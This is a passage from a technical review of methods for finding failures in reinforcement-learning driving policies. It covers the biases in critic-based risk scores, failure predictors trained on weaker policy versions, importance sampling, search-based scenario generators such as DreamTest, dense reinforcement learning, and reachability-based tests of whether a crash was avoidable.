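Even a network whose errors average zero produces a misleading list, because a search for the lowest scores also finds the most negative errors. Suppose that every candidate state has a true value of 8 and that the network's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest score then depends on how many candidates the tester examines:

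| Candidates | Average lowest score | True value of that state |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 | 8 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 8 |

Among 1,000 equally safe states, errors in the value estimate make the worst-looking one appear to have a crash chance above 40%. Decision theorists call this effect the optimizer's curse.

Now suppose 10 of the 1,000 states are dangerous, with a true value of 2. On average, the threshold of 4 flags 8.4 of them and 22.5 of the 990 safe states, so only 27% of the flagged states are dangerous. If 10 of 10,000 states are dangerous, the share falls to under 4%. The network is equally accurate in both cases, but a larger share of the flagged states are errors when failures are rarer.

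The action gap subtracts the lowest estimate from the highest, so overestimating the best action or underestimating the worst widens it. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) prove in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that if m actions are equally good and their errors are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by an average of (m − 1)/(m + 1). By symmetry, the lowest is too low by the same amount. With 21 steering angles and errors of up to 3 in either direction, the average gap is 2 × 3 × 20/22 ≈ 5.5 even where steering makes no difference, such as on an empty road. This exceeds the gap threshold of 5 from the four traffic situations.

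Errors bias the worst-case values of methods such as WocaR-RL, whose update takes the minimum over several estimates. With three equally good actions and errors of up to 1, each update target is too low by 0.5 on average, and TD learning spreads this bias to the values of earlier states.

Uesato and colleagues warn that the starting condition with the highest predicted chance of failure may not be risky at all. They therefore repeatedly draw a random batch of conditions and simulate the one with the highest prediction. A smaller batch makes the search less likely to pick a condition whose risk is greatly overestimated, but the batch is also less likely to contain a dangerous condition.

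### Which errors matter

For ranking states by V, an error shared by every state is harmless. It changes how many states fall below a fixed threshold but not their order. Differences between neighbouring states are more delicate. If e(s) is the error in the estimate for s, the one-step advantage r + γV(s′) − V(s) shifts by

γe(s′) − e(s)

In the VCAT example, the estimates were 6 and 2, the reward was zero and γ was 0.95. The target's advantage was −4.1. Errors of 3 have very different effects depending on where they occur:

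| Error in V(s) | Error in V(s′) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4.10 |
| +3 | +3 | −4.25 |
| 0 | +3 | −1.25 |
| +3 | 0 | −7.10 |

A constant offset c in the value estimate shifts the result by only (γ − 1)c, here −0.15. Overrating just the dangerous next state hides most of the damage, and overrating just the first state exaggerates it. When an episode ends in a crash, a constant offset shifts the last step's result by its full size, because the value after a crash is zero by definition and has no offset to cancel the first state's.

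Looking further ahead makes the advantage estimate depend less on the value estimate of the next state. PPO usually combines TD errors from many steps, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ per step. An error in only the next state's value is then multiplied by γ(1 − λ). With γ and λ both at 0.95, an error of 3 shifts the advantage by only 0.14, compared with 2.85 when using a single TD error. However, the estimate is also affected by randomness in all the later rewards, and an error in the first state's value still counts in full.

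Wong and Campajola's trading game shows that a critic can predict returns accurately overall and still fail to rank similar actions. The critic's explained variance was 0.93, so its typical error was about a quarter as large as the spread of the returns (√0.07 ≈ 0.26). That is accurate enough to tell good states from bad ones. To test whether the critic could also compare actions, Wong and Campajola took 24 states for each of five trained brokers and tried two trading speeds in each state, one slightly above and one slightly below the broker's choice. They simulated each option 32 times, using the same random market movements for both. The critic ranked the two options correctly in 51.7% of the 120 cases, no better than chance. Excluding the 49 cases in which the simulations did not show which option was better, the figure was 49.3%.

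This was a hard test because each episode had 5,000 steps and a single choice had little effect on the outcome. In driving, a choice such as braking at the edge of an intersection matters far more. But a driving policy also makes many small decisions, and a critic may be unable to rank those even if its explained variance is high.

For some attacks, the scale of the value estimate doesn't matter. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) altered an agent's camera images to lower its critic's estimate. The attack didn't need calibrated values, because any quantity that rises and falls with the predicted return can steer it. On a simulated walking task, the attack cut the reward by 26.07%, while a version that lowered the agent's prediction of its next reward cut it by only 4.84%. The critic was useful here because its estimate includes rewards beyond the next step.

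### Measured accuracy of critics

Early work measured overestimation. The deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm that learns action values, updates each estimate toward the highest estimate in the next state, so the selection effect occurs at every update. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN's estimates with the returns its policies earned and found overestimation in all 49 Atari games they tested. In two games, scores fell just as the estimates began to rise sharply. Their remedy, Double DQN, chooses an action with one network and takes that action's value from an older copy of the network.

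Fujimoto and colleagues found the same bias in actor-critic training for continuous control. On two simulated robots, the average value estimate over 10,000 states was clearly higher than the average return from 1,000 episodes.

PPO's critic estimates the value of the current policy without taking a maximum, so it doesn't have this bias, but its estimates can still be far off. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) found that value networks for a walking robot matched their training targets well, even on new data, but differed from the true values by about 50%. Agents trained without a value network earned almost ten times less reward. A critic can therefore help a lot in training and still be unreliable for finding where the policy is weak.

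Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that these problems persist. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimates action values in 56 of 57 Atari games, because the older copy of the network makes much the same errors as the current one. They reduced overestimation in 42 games by training two sets of action values, each of which evaluates the actions chosen by the other.

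Most of the recent evidence on PPO critics comes from language models. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) compares critics with reference values from repeated simulations. The ordinary critic's error generally grew as an answer progressed. At the last position measured, its mean squared error was about 0.15, compared with 0.05 for a critic that received privileged information. The ordinary critic ranked pairs of states at that position correctly about 78% of the time, and the privileged critic about 94%. *Hista and Numca* (2026) reports that a PPO critic tested on unseen problems was no better than using the average reward of a group of answers.

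Together, these results suggest that critics can often separate promising situations from poor ones, but do worse on unfamiliar data and worst on small differences between neighbouring states. A ranking accuracy of 78% would help a tester choose which scenarios to simulate first, but would be too low to justify skipping the simulations. It is uncertain how well these figures transfer to driving, where the state is much simpler than a half-written proof but crashes are rarer than wrong answers.

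### A blind spot shared with the policy

The target's own critic may fail in the same states as the target. KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human, using a neural network that both suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although human amateurs beat the adversary easily. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring.

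In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. On average, its prediction error stayed high until 40 to 50 moves before the end. A tester searching for positions with a low win estimate would have found nothing wrong until the game was almost over.

This is to be expected, because KataGo learned both its moves and its win estimates from games against itself, in which this attack apparently rarely came up. It tends to avoid or handle well the positions it rates as dangerous. The weaknesses that survive training are therefore likely to be in positions that the critic rates as safe.

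KataGo judged the decisive positions more accurately when it searched more continuations, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. That much search takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary's own win estimates changed more slowly and were less confident. Because one side's win in Go is the other's loss, the adversary's estimate also gives a value for the target, learned from games that include the attack. Positions where the two estimates disagreed strongly would have been good places to search. For driving, this favors a surrogate trained on encounters with an adversary, even when the tester can read the target's critic. The surrogate will have its own errors, but it is less likely to share the policy's blind spot.

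### Ensembles and pessimistic estimates

An ensemble is a group of networks that estimate the same value. The tester can combine their scores in several ways. In the earlier example with 10 dangerous and 990 safe states, a second network with the same accuracy and independent errors would give these average results:

| Flag a state if | Dangerous states flagged | Safe states flagged |
|---|---|---|
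| one network's score is below 4 | 8.4 | 22.5 |
| the lower of two scores is below 4 | 9.7 | 44.5 |
| both scores are below 4 | 7.1 | 0.5 |
| the average of two scores is below 4 | 9.2 | 2.3 |

Averaging the networks' value estimates finds more of the dangerous states than using one network does, and it removes nine tenths of the false alarms. Taking the lower estimate, the pessimistic choice, misses the fewest dangerous states but doubles the false alarms.

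Fujimoto and colleagues use the lower of two value estimates in TD3, their training algorithm. They accept some underestimation because a policy avoids actions that look bad, so those errors spread less than overestimates do. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) treats this underestimation as a problem that needs its own correction. Underestimation causes more trouble in testing than in training, because a search for low values selects the underestimated states.

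Real networks rarely have independent errors. If the errors in the example have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five networks reduces the standard deviation only from 2 to 1.55, and no number of networks can bring it below 1.41. Nagarajan and colleagues found that two sets of action values overestimated more when they shared most of a network than when they came from separate networks, which often underestimated. Training each set on its own data reduced overestimation further, but it substantially lowered the agents' scores when the networks were separate. Training took only 11% longer than Double DQN when the two sets shared layers and 25% longer when they used separate networks.

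Agreement among the networks is also weak evidence of safety when they all learned in a similar way. Wang and colleagues trained a Go adversary only against KataGo, and it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but human players who learned the ring attack have beaten both programs and several others, so training the programs separately had not removed the weakness they shared.

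### Distributions and calibration curves

A distributional critic estimates the probabilities of different returns instead of a single average, which helps when the same average can arise in different ways. If slow but safe crossings earn 6, a value of 6 may mean that a slow arrival is certain, or that there is a 20% chance of a crash and an 80% chance of a fast arrival. Only the second case has a low tail, and a tester can rank states by that tail. But the spread measures how much outcomes vary and is little guide to whether the estimate is right. A network trained on no crashes in some situation can wrongly predict a narrow range of good returns there. The tail also takes more episodes to learn than the average, because it depends on the rarest data.

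To make a calibration curve, the tester groups states by their estimated value, simulates some from each group, and plots each group's average return against its average estimate. In the example with one network, the flagged states have an average estimate of 2.8 but an average true value of 6.4. The curve would show this gap and let the tester correct the estimates.

Correcting the scores with a calibration curve leaves the states in the same order as long as the curve keeps rising, so the false alarms remain among them. The curve is also valid only for states like those that produced it. One from ordinary traffic may look excellent and still be no guide to encounters with an adversary. The curve matters most for the group with the lowest scores, where it is usually based on the fewest states.

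### Checking flagged states with new simulations

The most direct remedy is to restart the simulator from a flagged state K times and average the returns. The average has no systematic error for that policy and that adversary, and its standard error is σ/√K, where σ is the standard deviation of the return. If the chance of a crash is 10%, σ is 6, and the average of eight runs has a standard error of 2.1, which makes it no more accurate than the network estimate it is meant to check.

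Suppose the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting an error of size d, with a 5% chance of a false verdict when the estimate is correct. The number of runs per state is approximately

K = (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / d² ≈ 7.85 σ² / d²

| Crash chance | Error of 3 | Error of 2 | Error of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 runs | 71 runs | 283 runs |
| 40% | 84 runs | 189 runs | 754 runs |

An error of 1 in the value estimate corresponds to 5 percentage points of crash probability, and an error of 3 corresponds to 15 points. The formula relies on a normal approximation, so for much rarer crashes the tester should use exact binomial limits instead.

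A workable check has five steps:

1. Freeze the target policy and the adversary, and save the simulator's state for every flagged situation.
2. Choose the smallest error that would change what happens next, such as 3, and read off K.
3. Run K new simulations from each flagged state. Don't reuse the runs that trained the network or put the state on the list, because that would bring the selection effect back.
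4. Count the crashes as well as the estimated reward. If the reward is a wrong guess, returns computed from it will confirm the surrogate's mistakes.
5. Repeat the check on a random sample of states that the list left out.

In the running example, checking the 31 flagged states with 84 runs each takes about 2,600 runs, compared with 84,000 for all 1,000 candidates. With 31 tests, one or two correct estimates will look wrong by chance. Limiting the chance of even one such false alarm to 5% roughly doubles the number of runs.

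Other questions need fewer runs. To check whether the network is biased on average, the tester can run one simulation from each of many states. With σ = 6 and network errors of 2, about 310 runs are enough to detect an average bias of 1. To compare two actions in the same state, the tester can use the same random numbers for both, as Wong and Campajola did. If the paired returns have a correlation of 0.8, detecting an error of 3 in their difference takes 13 pairs of runs instead of 63.

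Misses are the hardest errors to find. In the example, the list leaves out 1.6 of the 10 dangerous states, which are among 969 unflagged ones. A random sample of 100 unflagged states would contain an average of 0.16 of them, so the fifth step will usually find none. That step can reveal a network that is badly wrong across a region, but finding a few isolated misses takes a second search with a different score or a different adversary.

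## Predicting failure and choosing which scenarios to run

A value function doesn't have to estimate the target's reward. Suppose an adversary receives 1 if the episode ends in a failure and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Its return is then always 1 or 0, so its expected return is the probability of a failure. As Uesato and colleagues point out, a failure probability predictor is therefore the value function of such an adversary:

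f(x) = P(the target policy fails, given that the episode starts from x)

Here x is a starting condition, such as the shape of a race track, and the probability is taken over everything random that happens afterwards. The tester has to define a failure but doesn't have to guess the reward used to train the target, which removes one source of error in surrogate value networks. With the arrive-or-crash reward of the earlier examples, f and the target's value rank starting conditions in opposite order.

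This adversary only chooses where the episode starts. If it knew f exactly, it would find a failure fastest by repeatedly running the condition with the highest f.

### Learning from weaker versions

Because a reliable policy rarely fails, Uesato and colleagues train the predictor on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the same policy, which the developer can record during training at no extra cost. The search has four steps:

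1. For every training episode, record the starting condition x, a description θ of the version that was driving, and whether it failed. θ contains the stage of training and the amount of random noise added to the actions.
2. Train a network to predict the chance of failure from x and θ. Leave out the start of training, when the policy fails almost everywhere.
3. Set θ to the final version, draw many random starting conditions, and simulate the one with the highest predicted risk.
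4. Repeat step 3 with new draws until the policy fails.

For the driving task, twelve numbers describe a track, and the predictor is a small network that takes about five minutes to train on the last 150,000 episodes.

The method assumes that weak and strong versions of the policy fail in related ways. In the ideal case, the risk splits into two factors, f(x,θ) = g(x)h(θ), where g measures the difficulty of condition x and h measures how failure-prone version θ is. If the earlier versions fail 100 times as often as the final one, they supply 100 times as many examples for learning g. It is still hard to learn h for the final version, but the search only requires ranking the conditions by risk, so a predictor that overestimates every risk by a factor of four selects the same tracks. However, if late training removes one kind of failure and introduces another, ranking by g selects the wrong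 tracks.

More draws in step 3 found failures in fewer episodes in these experiments, despite the risk of selecting overestimates. The median number of driving episodes needed to find a failure was 23 with 100 draws per episode, 5 with 1,000 and 3 with 10,000.

### Estimating how often the policy fails

Finding a crash doesn't tell the tester how common crashes are. Importance sampling answers that question by simulating risky conditions more often than they occur and then giving each failure a smaller weight. If p(x) is the probability of x in ordinary testing and q(x) its probability under the new distribution, called the proposal, the estimate from n runs is

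(1/n) Σᵢ Cᵢ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where Cᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average for any proposal that can produce every condition in which the policy may fail. Its variance depends on q through the sum of p(x)²f(x)/q(x) over all conditions, and this sum is smallest when

q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x)

Suppose there are two types of track. Type A makes up 99% of random draws and type B the other 1%, and the predictor predicts both failure rates exactly.

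| Track type | Random draws | Failure rate | Square root | Draws under the proposal | Weight of one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 0.1% | 0.032 | 87.5% | 1.13 |
| B | 1% | 20% | 0.447 | 12.5% | 0.08 |

The true failure rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.299%. Under the proposal, the policy fails in 0.875 × 0.001 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 2.6% of runs, almost nine times as often, and the weights bring the average back to 0.299%.

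Although this sampling produces nine times as many failures, a given accuracy still takes about 43% as many runs as random testing, because a third of all failures happen on type A tracks, where they stay rare. Drawing tracks in proportion to the risk, without the square root, would send two thirds of the runs to type B but would not reduce the number of runs needed, because the variance would be the same as in random testing.

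To sample from the proposal, the tester draws a track at random and accepts it with probability √f(x). The tester therefore accepts 45% of type B tracks and 3% of type A tracks. Only accepted tracks are simulated, so each rejected track requires just one evaluation of the network.

### When the predictor misses a type of failure

Now suppose the weaker versions never failed on type B, and the predictor estimates type B's risk of failure at one in a million. The proposal then draws type B only about once in 3,100 runs, although type B accounts for two thirds of all failures. Each type B failure carries a weight of 31, which keeps the estimator unbiased.

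That guarantee is of little use to someone who runs one short test. No type B failure would occur in 94% of 1,000-run tests, and the average estimate from those tests would be about 0.1%, a third of the true rate. In the remaining 6%, a single type B failure would push the estimate above 3%, about ten times too high. The low estimates would also look precise, because their samples would contain no sign of the missing failures.

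Several adjustments reduce the damage:

- Replace the square root with a smaller power of f. With a fourth root, the proposal draws type B once in about 560 runs.
- Set a minimum for the predictions. With a floor of 0.1%, both types get the same predicted risk, and the proposal becomes ordinary random testing.
- Run random tests in parallel, as Uesato and colleagues suggest. If these find several failures, use their estimate, and otherwise use the one from importance sampling. At worst this doubles the cost of random testing.

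In the example, 1,000 random runs have an 86% chance of including at least one type B failure, so the parallel test would probably expose the mistake, though it probably wouldn't for a policy that fails once in 100,000 episodes. Uesato and colleagues note that a predictor trained on weaker versions usually overestimates risk, which is safer than underestimating it. For the humanoid, they used a predictor that compares each condition with its nearest neighbours in the training data and assigns a higher risk when those neighbours are far away.

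### Results in the racing simulator

The table compares the predictor with random testing. The first-failure figures are medians over five agents. The failure-rate figures give the number of runs needed to estimate the rate within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

| Task | With the predictor | Random testing |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, first failure | 5 | 1,000 |
| Driving, failure rate | 750 | 11,000 |
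| Humanoid, first failure | 33 | 110,000 |
| Humanoid, failure rate | 15,000 | 510,000 |

For the median driving agent, the search for a failure took 1.1 minutes instead of 2.7 hours, or about 6 minutes including the time to train the predictor. The gain is smaller for estimating the failure rate because the tester has to cover every kind of failure, whereas a search can stop at the first. Uesato and colleagues checked the estimates by running 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones. The estimates were accurate, which suggests that the predictor had not missed a major type of failure. Such a check is only possible with a fast simulator.

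Rerunning the conditions that caused failures in training is simpler than using a failure predictor. For the humanoid, this needed a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, and for one agent none of the old failures recurred. It did not help in driving, because the agents had trained on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test. Fewer than 20 training tracks could also occur in the test, and none of them led to a failure. The predictor still found failures quickly, so it must have learned something about difficult tracks in general.

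The estimates can also help developers choose which version to deploy. Across 50 versions of the humanoid policy, reliability did not improve steadily with training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those versions. The version chosen by testing with the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

### Do old failures recur?

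Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, checked how well failures recorded in training predict failures of the final policy. They took three training logs and ran most of the recorded conditions again with the finished agent. One agent parks a car in highway-env, one keeps a humanoid upright, and one, DonkeyCar, follows a road using camera images. Their counts imply the following approximate rates:

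| Agent | Conditions run again | Old failures that failed again | Old successes that now failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 40% | 0.5% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 40% | 4% |
| DonkeyCar | 5,162 | 60% | 6% |

In two of the systems, the final version was about ten times as likely to fail in a condition where an earlier version had failed, and in parking it was roughly 90 times as likely. This is good evidence for the assumption that weak and strong versions fail in related ways. However, a training log is a poor guide to exactly which conditions the final agent will fail in, since about half of the recorded failures no longer occurred. Some of the changes are due to chance, because each condition ran only once with the final agent.

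A failure predictor is less reliable in conditions missing from its training data. Given one parking condition that led to failure and one that didn't, a classifier like that of Uesato and colleagues ranked the failing one as riskier 68% of the time. For parking slots absent from the training data, it did so only 43% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Searching instead of sampling

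Drawing random conditions and keeping the riskiest can only find what the generator happens to produce. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, introduced Indago, a tool that modifies conditions to raise their predicted risk. Its hill-climbing search starts from a condition that caused a failure in training and works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the predicted risk with respect to each number in the condition.
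2. Change the number with the largest effect, in the direction that raises the risk, and discard any invalid result.
3. Keep the best of several such changes, and repeat until time runs out.
4. Run the policy from the final condition to see whether it really fails.

In a parking task, the gradient might show that the car's initial heading matters most, and the search would then turn the car further from its slot. Indago also includes a genetic algorithm, which combines parts of several risky conditions. Biagiola and Tonella report that Indago found 50% more failures than the sampling method of Uesato and colleagues, and that these failures were 78% more diverse.

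A search that starts from known failures may return to them. Xu and colleagues object that earlier comparisons counted these repeats, so they count only failures absent from the training log. One set of DonkeyCar tests averaged 36.8 failures, of which 33.0 were exact repeats. The next table shows the average number of new failures in 50 simulations. MDPFuzz is a search method that has no failure predictor and runs every candidate in the simulator.

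| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing or MDPFuzz, whichever found more | 0.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Classifier, riskiest of 3,000 draws | 2.0 | 11.6 | 4.2 |
| Classifier, genetic search | 5.4 | 9.4 | 0.4 |
| Classifier, hill climbing | 4.8 | 10.8 | 5.7 |
| DreamTest, riskiest of 3,000 draws | 4.6 | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| DreamTest, genetic search | 9.7 | 8.9 | 5.6 |
| DreamTest, hill climbing | 10.2 | 10.7 | 5.3 |

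By this count, search clearly beats sampling only in parking. Using a predictor at all makes a larger and more consistent difference than choosing search over sampling, although even the best single predictor was wrong about most of the conditions it selected.

DreamTest replaces the classifier with a world model, a network that learns from the training log how each episode unfolds step by step. Given a new starting condition, it simulates several episodes internally, including the agent's actions, and computes

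score = Σₜ P(the episode ends at step t) × P(failure, if it ends at step t)

If an imagined episode has a 10% chance of ending at step 1, with a failure probability of 0.8, and otherwise ends at step 2, with a failure probability of 0.2, its score is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. The final score is the average over all the imagined episodes. It estimates the same adversary's value as the classifier, but by simulating the episode step by step instead of predicting the outcome from the start. DreamTest needs the full record of every step, which an outside tester may not have.

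The benefit of imagined episodes depends on how much the starting condition determines the outcome. For the humanoid, a classifier using the same learned representation predicted failures almost as well without them, probably because the initial pose largely determines whether the robot falls. For DonkeyCar, where leaving the road depends on how the car handles a series of bends, removing the imagined episodes cut the main accuracy measure from 0.39 to 0.18.

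Averaging an ensemble of ten world models also raised the best results from 10.2 to 14.5 new failures in parking, from 12.7 to 21.5 for the humanoid and from 7.7 to 12.2 for DonkeyCar.

Other testers change what the search looks for. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) adds to Indago a second objective that rewards conditions unlike those already found. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that combine learned models with genetic algorithms to find faulty sequences of states and actions, not just risky starting points. STARLA (Zolfagharian and colleagues, 2023) is one such method.

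### Dense reinforcement learning

In traffic, much of the danger comes from what other drivers do after the scenario starts. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extended importance sampling to the behaviour of the surrounding cars. If drivers cut in at some moment with a probability of 0.1%, and the test raises this to 10%, a crash after such a cut-in counts as one hundredth of a crash.

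An episode's weight is the product of the ratios at all its steps, so weights can vary widely when the test alters every step. If each of 100 steps contributed a factor of either 0.8 or 1.25, the weights could differ by more than 19 orders of magnitude, and a few episodes would dominate the estimate. Feng and colleagues therefore let the other cars drive normally nearly all the time. A neural network sets only the probability that the most dangerous nearby car makes a hostile manoeuvre at a critical moment.

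Training that network is difficult because crashes are so rare. Feng and colleagues call a state uncritical if Q(s,b) = V(s) for every action b of the surrounding cars, so that nothing they do at that step changes the expected outcome. In the terms used earlier, the adversary's action gap is zero. On average, such a state contributes nothing to the training of the adversary's policy ν:

Σ_b ν(b|s) Q(s,b) ∇ν(b|s)/ν(b|s) = V(s) ∇ Σ_b ν(b|s) = 0

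The last step holds because the probabilities always sum to 1. In a finite sample, however, non-critical states add noise. Dense reinforcement learning deletes them and connects each critical state directly to the next, so TD learning propagates the effect of a crash back through a few relevant states instead of hundreds of irrelevant ones. Feng and colleagues prove that deleting the non-critical states leaves the average update unchanged and never increases its variance. If the size of the updates is unrelated to whether a state is critical, keeping 1% of the states reduces the variance to at most 1% of its original value.

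Knowing which states are critical would require the value function that training is meant to produce, so Feng and colleagues instead use a traffic model to calculate a cautious estimate of the crash risk over a short period, such as the next second. Including too many states only adds noise, whereas leaving out a critical one removes useful information.

In a test of dense learning, eight cars were trained to make an automated vehicle crash on a three-lane highway. The reward was 20 for a crash and 0 otherwise, without discounting, so the value of a state was 20 times the probability of a crash from that state. Dense learning discarded 99.3% of the steps and learned to cause crashes, while PPO with all the data made no progress.

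#### The speed-up

The goal of the main evaluation was an accurate crash rate in normal traffic. On a 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, the simulated vehicle crashed about once in 6 million ordinary episodes. In the trained traffic it crashed about once in 300, before weighting. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% of its true value took an average of 91,000 episodes instead of 190 million, a speed-up of about 2,100. The speed-up was between 940 and 2,300 in the other highway tests, which had routes of up to 25 kilometres, and 2,370 at a simulated roundabout.

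Feng and colleagues also tested a real car in virtual traffic on two closed tracks. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests. Ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million, so the method was over 100,000 times faster. However, they had simplified the traffic models for these trials, because the full models would still have required around 10,000 laps. The earlier speed-up of about 2,000 is therefore a better guide to what the method achieves in realistic traffic.

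One failed variant resembles the example with the two types of track. When the hostile traffic learned only from episodes generated by its own current policy, the number of crashes rose during training, but the final test underestimated the crash rate. If the policy gives a dangerous manoeuvre almost no probability, the training data no longer contain the crashes that manoeuvre would cause, so training cannot correct the mistake. Feng and colleagues solved this by collecting all the training data with a fixed policy that gives the hostile manoeuvre a 1% probability and otherwise follows normal driving.

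The trained traffic also produced an accurate estimate for a second driving model without retraining, about 1,000 times faster than ordinary testing. The studies above have not shown that predictors learned from one policy's training log transfer in this way, because they test each predictor only on the agent that supplied its data.

### Recent driving testers

Work from 2025 and 2026 combines predictors with other ways of saving simulation time. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) warns that surrogate models often make testing less realistic. One response is to guide scenario selection with a real simulation that takes less compute. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) tests the planner on recorded traffic scenes, where its decisions do not affect what happens next. The results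 help select scenes for full simulations, where its decisions do have an effect.

*SimFusion* (2026) decides for each scenario whether to use a fast, simple simulator or a slow, detailed one. Its classifiers predict where the two simulators' results would differ, and the detailed simulator runs mainly in those scenarios. Across three driving case studies, this method found 1.6 times as many failures as testing with a surrogate model, and 2.1 times as many as using the detailed simulator alone.

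*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) combines an adversarial car with a search over starting conditions. It first trains the car by reinforcement learning in highway-env and records the manoeuvres that lead to crashes. A genetic algorithm then replays these manoeuvres from other positions, lanes and speeds, with the target policy choosing its actions anew each time. For the same number of tests, this found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the adversarial car alone. A failure counts as valid only if the adversarial car kept a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre. The roughly 200 distinct failures of each target policy fell into about 12 patterns, so a long list of crashes may come from a small number of weaknesses.

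None of these methods can certify that no worse scenario remains. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that search and learning are approximate and cannot guarantee finding the most critical scenarios. Importance sampling does have a guarantee, but it applies only to the average over many repeated tests and to the traffic distribution the tester specified.

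## Separating policy weaknesses from unavoidable crashes

A crash reveals a weakness in the target policy only if better driving could have prevented it. We can't determine this from a low state value, as the earlier example of the skid toward a barrier showed, or from a predicted failure probability, because both describe the outcomes of one particular policy.

An adversary rewarded for collisions gets the same reward for hitting a car that could not have escaped as for exposing a mistake by the driving policy. Unavoidable crashes are also poor training data. *From Attacks to Curricula* explains that if every action ends in a crash, the return is very low whatever the policy does. Training then provides no signal about which action was better, and the policy may become overcautious. Several recent methods therefore add a second function that estimates whether any admissible way of driving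 would still avoid the collision.

### Looking for an escape

A direct way to test whether a crash was avoidable is to put another driver in the same scenario. *From Attacks to Curricula* defines a scenario as solvable if at least one policy can handle it safely, but tests only one, a rule-based expert that knows the other vehicles' future paths. A different driver might succeed where this expert fails. The expert may also avoid a crash by braking before the other car does anything unusual, which no real driver would know to do.

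*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang et al., 2026) removes this advantage. Its method first plans an attack against a car that doesn't react, then holds the attack fixed and searches for a response by the car. The response may start only after the attack becomes visible and a short delay passes. In one example, another vehicle cuts in and slows down, and braking at 2.8 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision. *RiskStage* (2026) keeps a conflict only if a search finds a response that stays on the road, avoids all other traffic and begins before the first collision.

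*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a quicker rule. A collision counts as avoidable if, at some sampled moment in the last two seconds, the car had 5 metres of free space to one side or enough clear road to stop. The stopping distance at v m/s is v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres, or 18.8 metres at 15 m/s. *Teach-to-Crash* treats meeting this rule as only weak evidence that the driving system could have avoided the crash.

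### The largest feasible region

An adversary in training needs an answer at every step, which calls for a function of the state. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, take one from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that works out which states a system can be kept safe from. It starts with a function h(s) that is positive during a collision and zero or negative otherwise. The feasible value function is

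V_h*(s) = min_π max_t h(s_t)

where s₀ = s and the minimum is over all policies the car could follow. Unlike the ordinary state value, V_h* depends on the worst moment of the episode instead of a sum of rewards, on the best possible driver instead of the target, and is better when it is lower. The largest feasible region is the set of states where V_h*(s) ≤ 0, meaning that at least one policy avoids every collision.

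*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) also defines a smaller region for each policy, consisting of the states from which that policy stays safe. The largest feasible region is the union of these regions.

Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s toward a truck that blocks the whole road. It can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 metres to stop, but the target policy starts braking only at 8 metres. The policy crashes from both 12 metres and 8 metres, so its state value is low at both distances. The crash from 12 metres is the policy's fault because the state is still feasible, whereas no policy could stop in time from 8 metres.

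In every crash, the vehicle passes through infeasible states just before impact. To find the mistake, a tester has to go back to the last feasible state and check whether the target had an action that would have kept it in the feasible region.

The definition also needs an assumption about the other vehicles. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) describes the classical version, which takes the worst case over all disturbances within given bounds. If another driver may swerve at any moment, few states near that driver are feasible. Chen and colleagues minimise only over the target's driving, so which states they count as feasible depends on how the other vehicles in their data behave.

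Random traffic can also make a low-risk state count as infeasible. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) defines V_h* as the lowest achievable probability of a violation, and a state is feasible only if that probability is zero. By this standard, even the empty road in the earlier example is infeasible, because its best action still carries a 5% chance of a crash. A tester can avoid this by fixing the other vehicles' behaviour or by treating states with a small crash risk as feasible.

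Exact calculation works only for small systems. The usual method divides the state space into a grid, which Ganai and colleagues report is practical for at most six dimensions. Describing the positions, headings and speeds of two cars takes eight numbers, and a grid with 40 values for each would have about 6.6 trillion points.

### Learning the region from recorded driving

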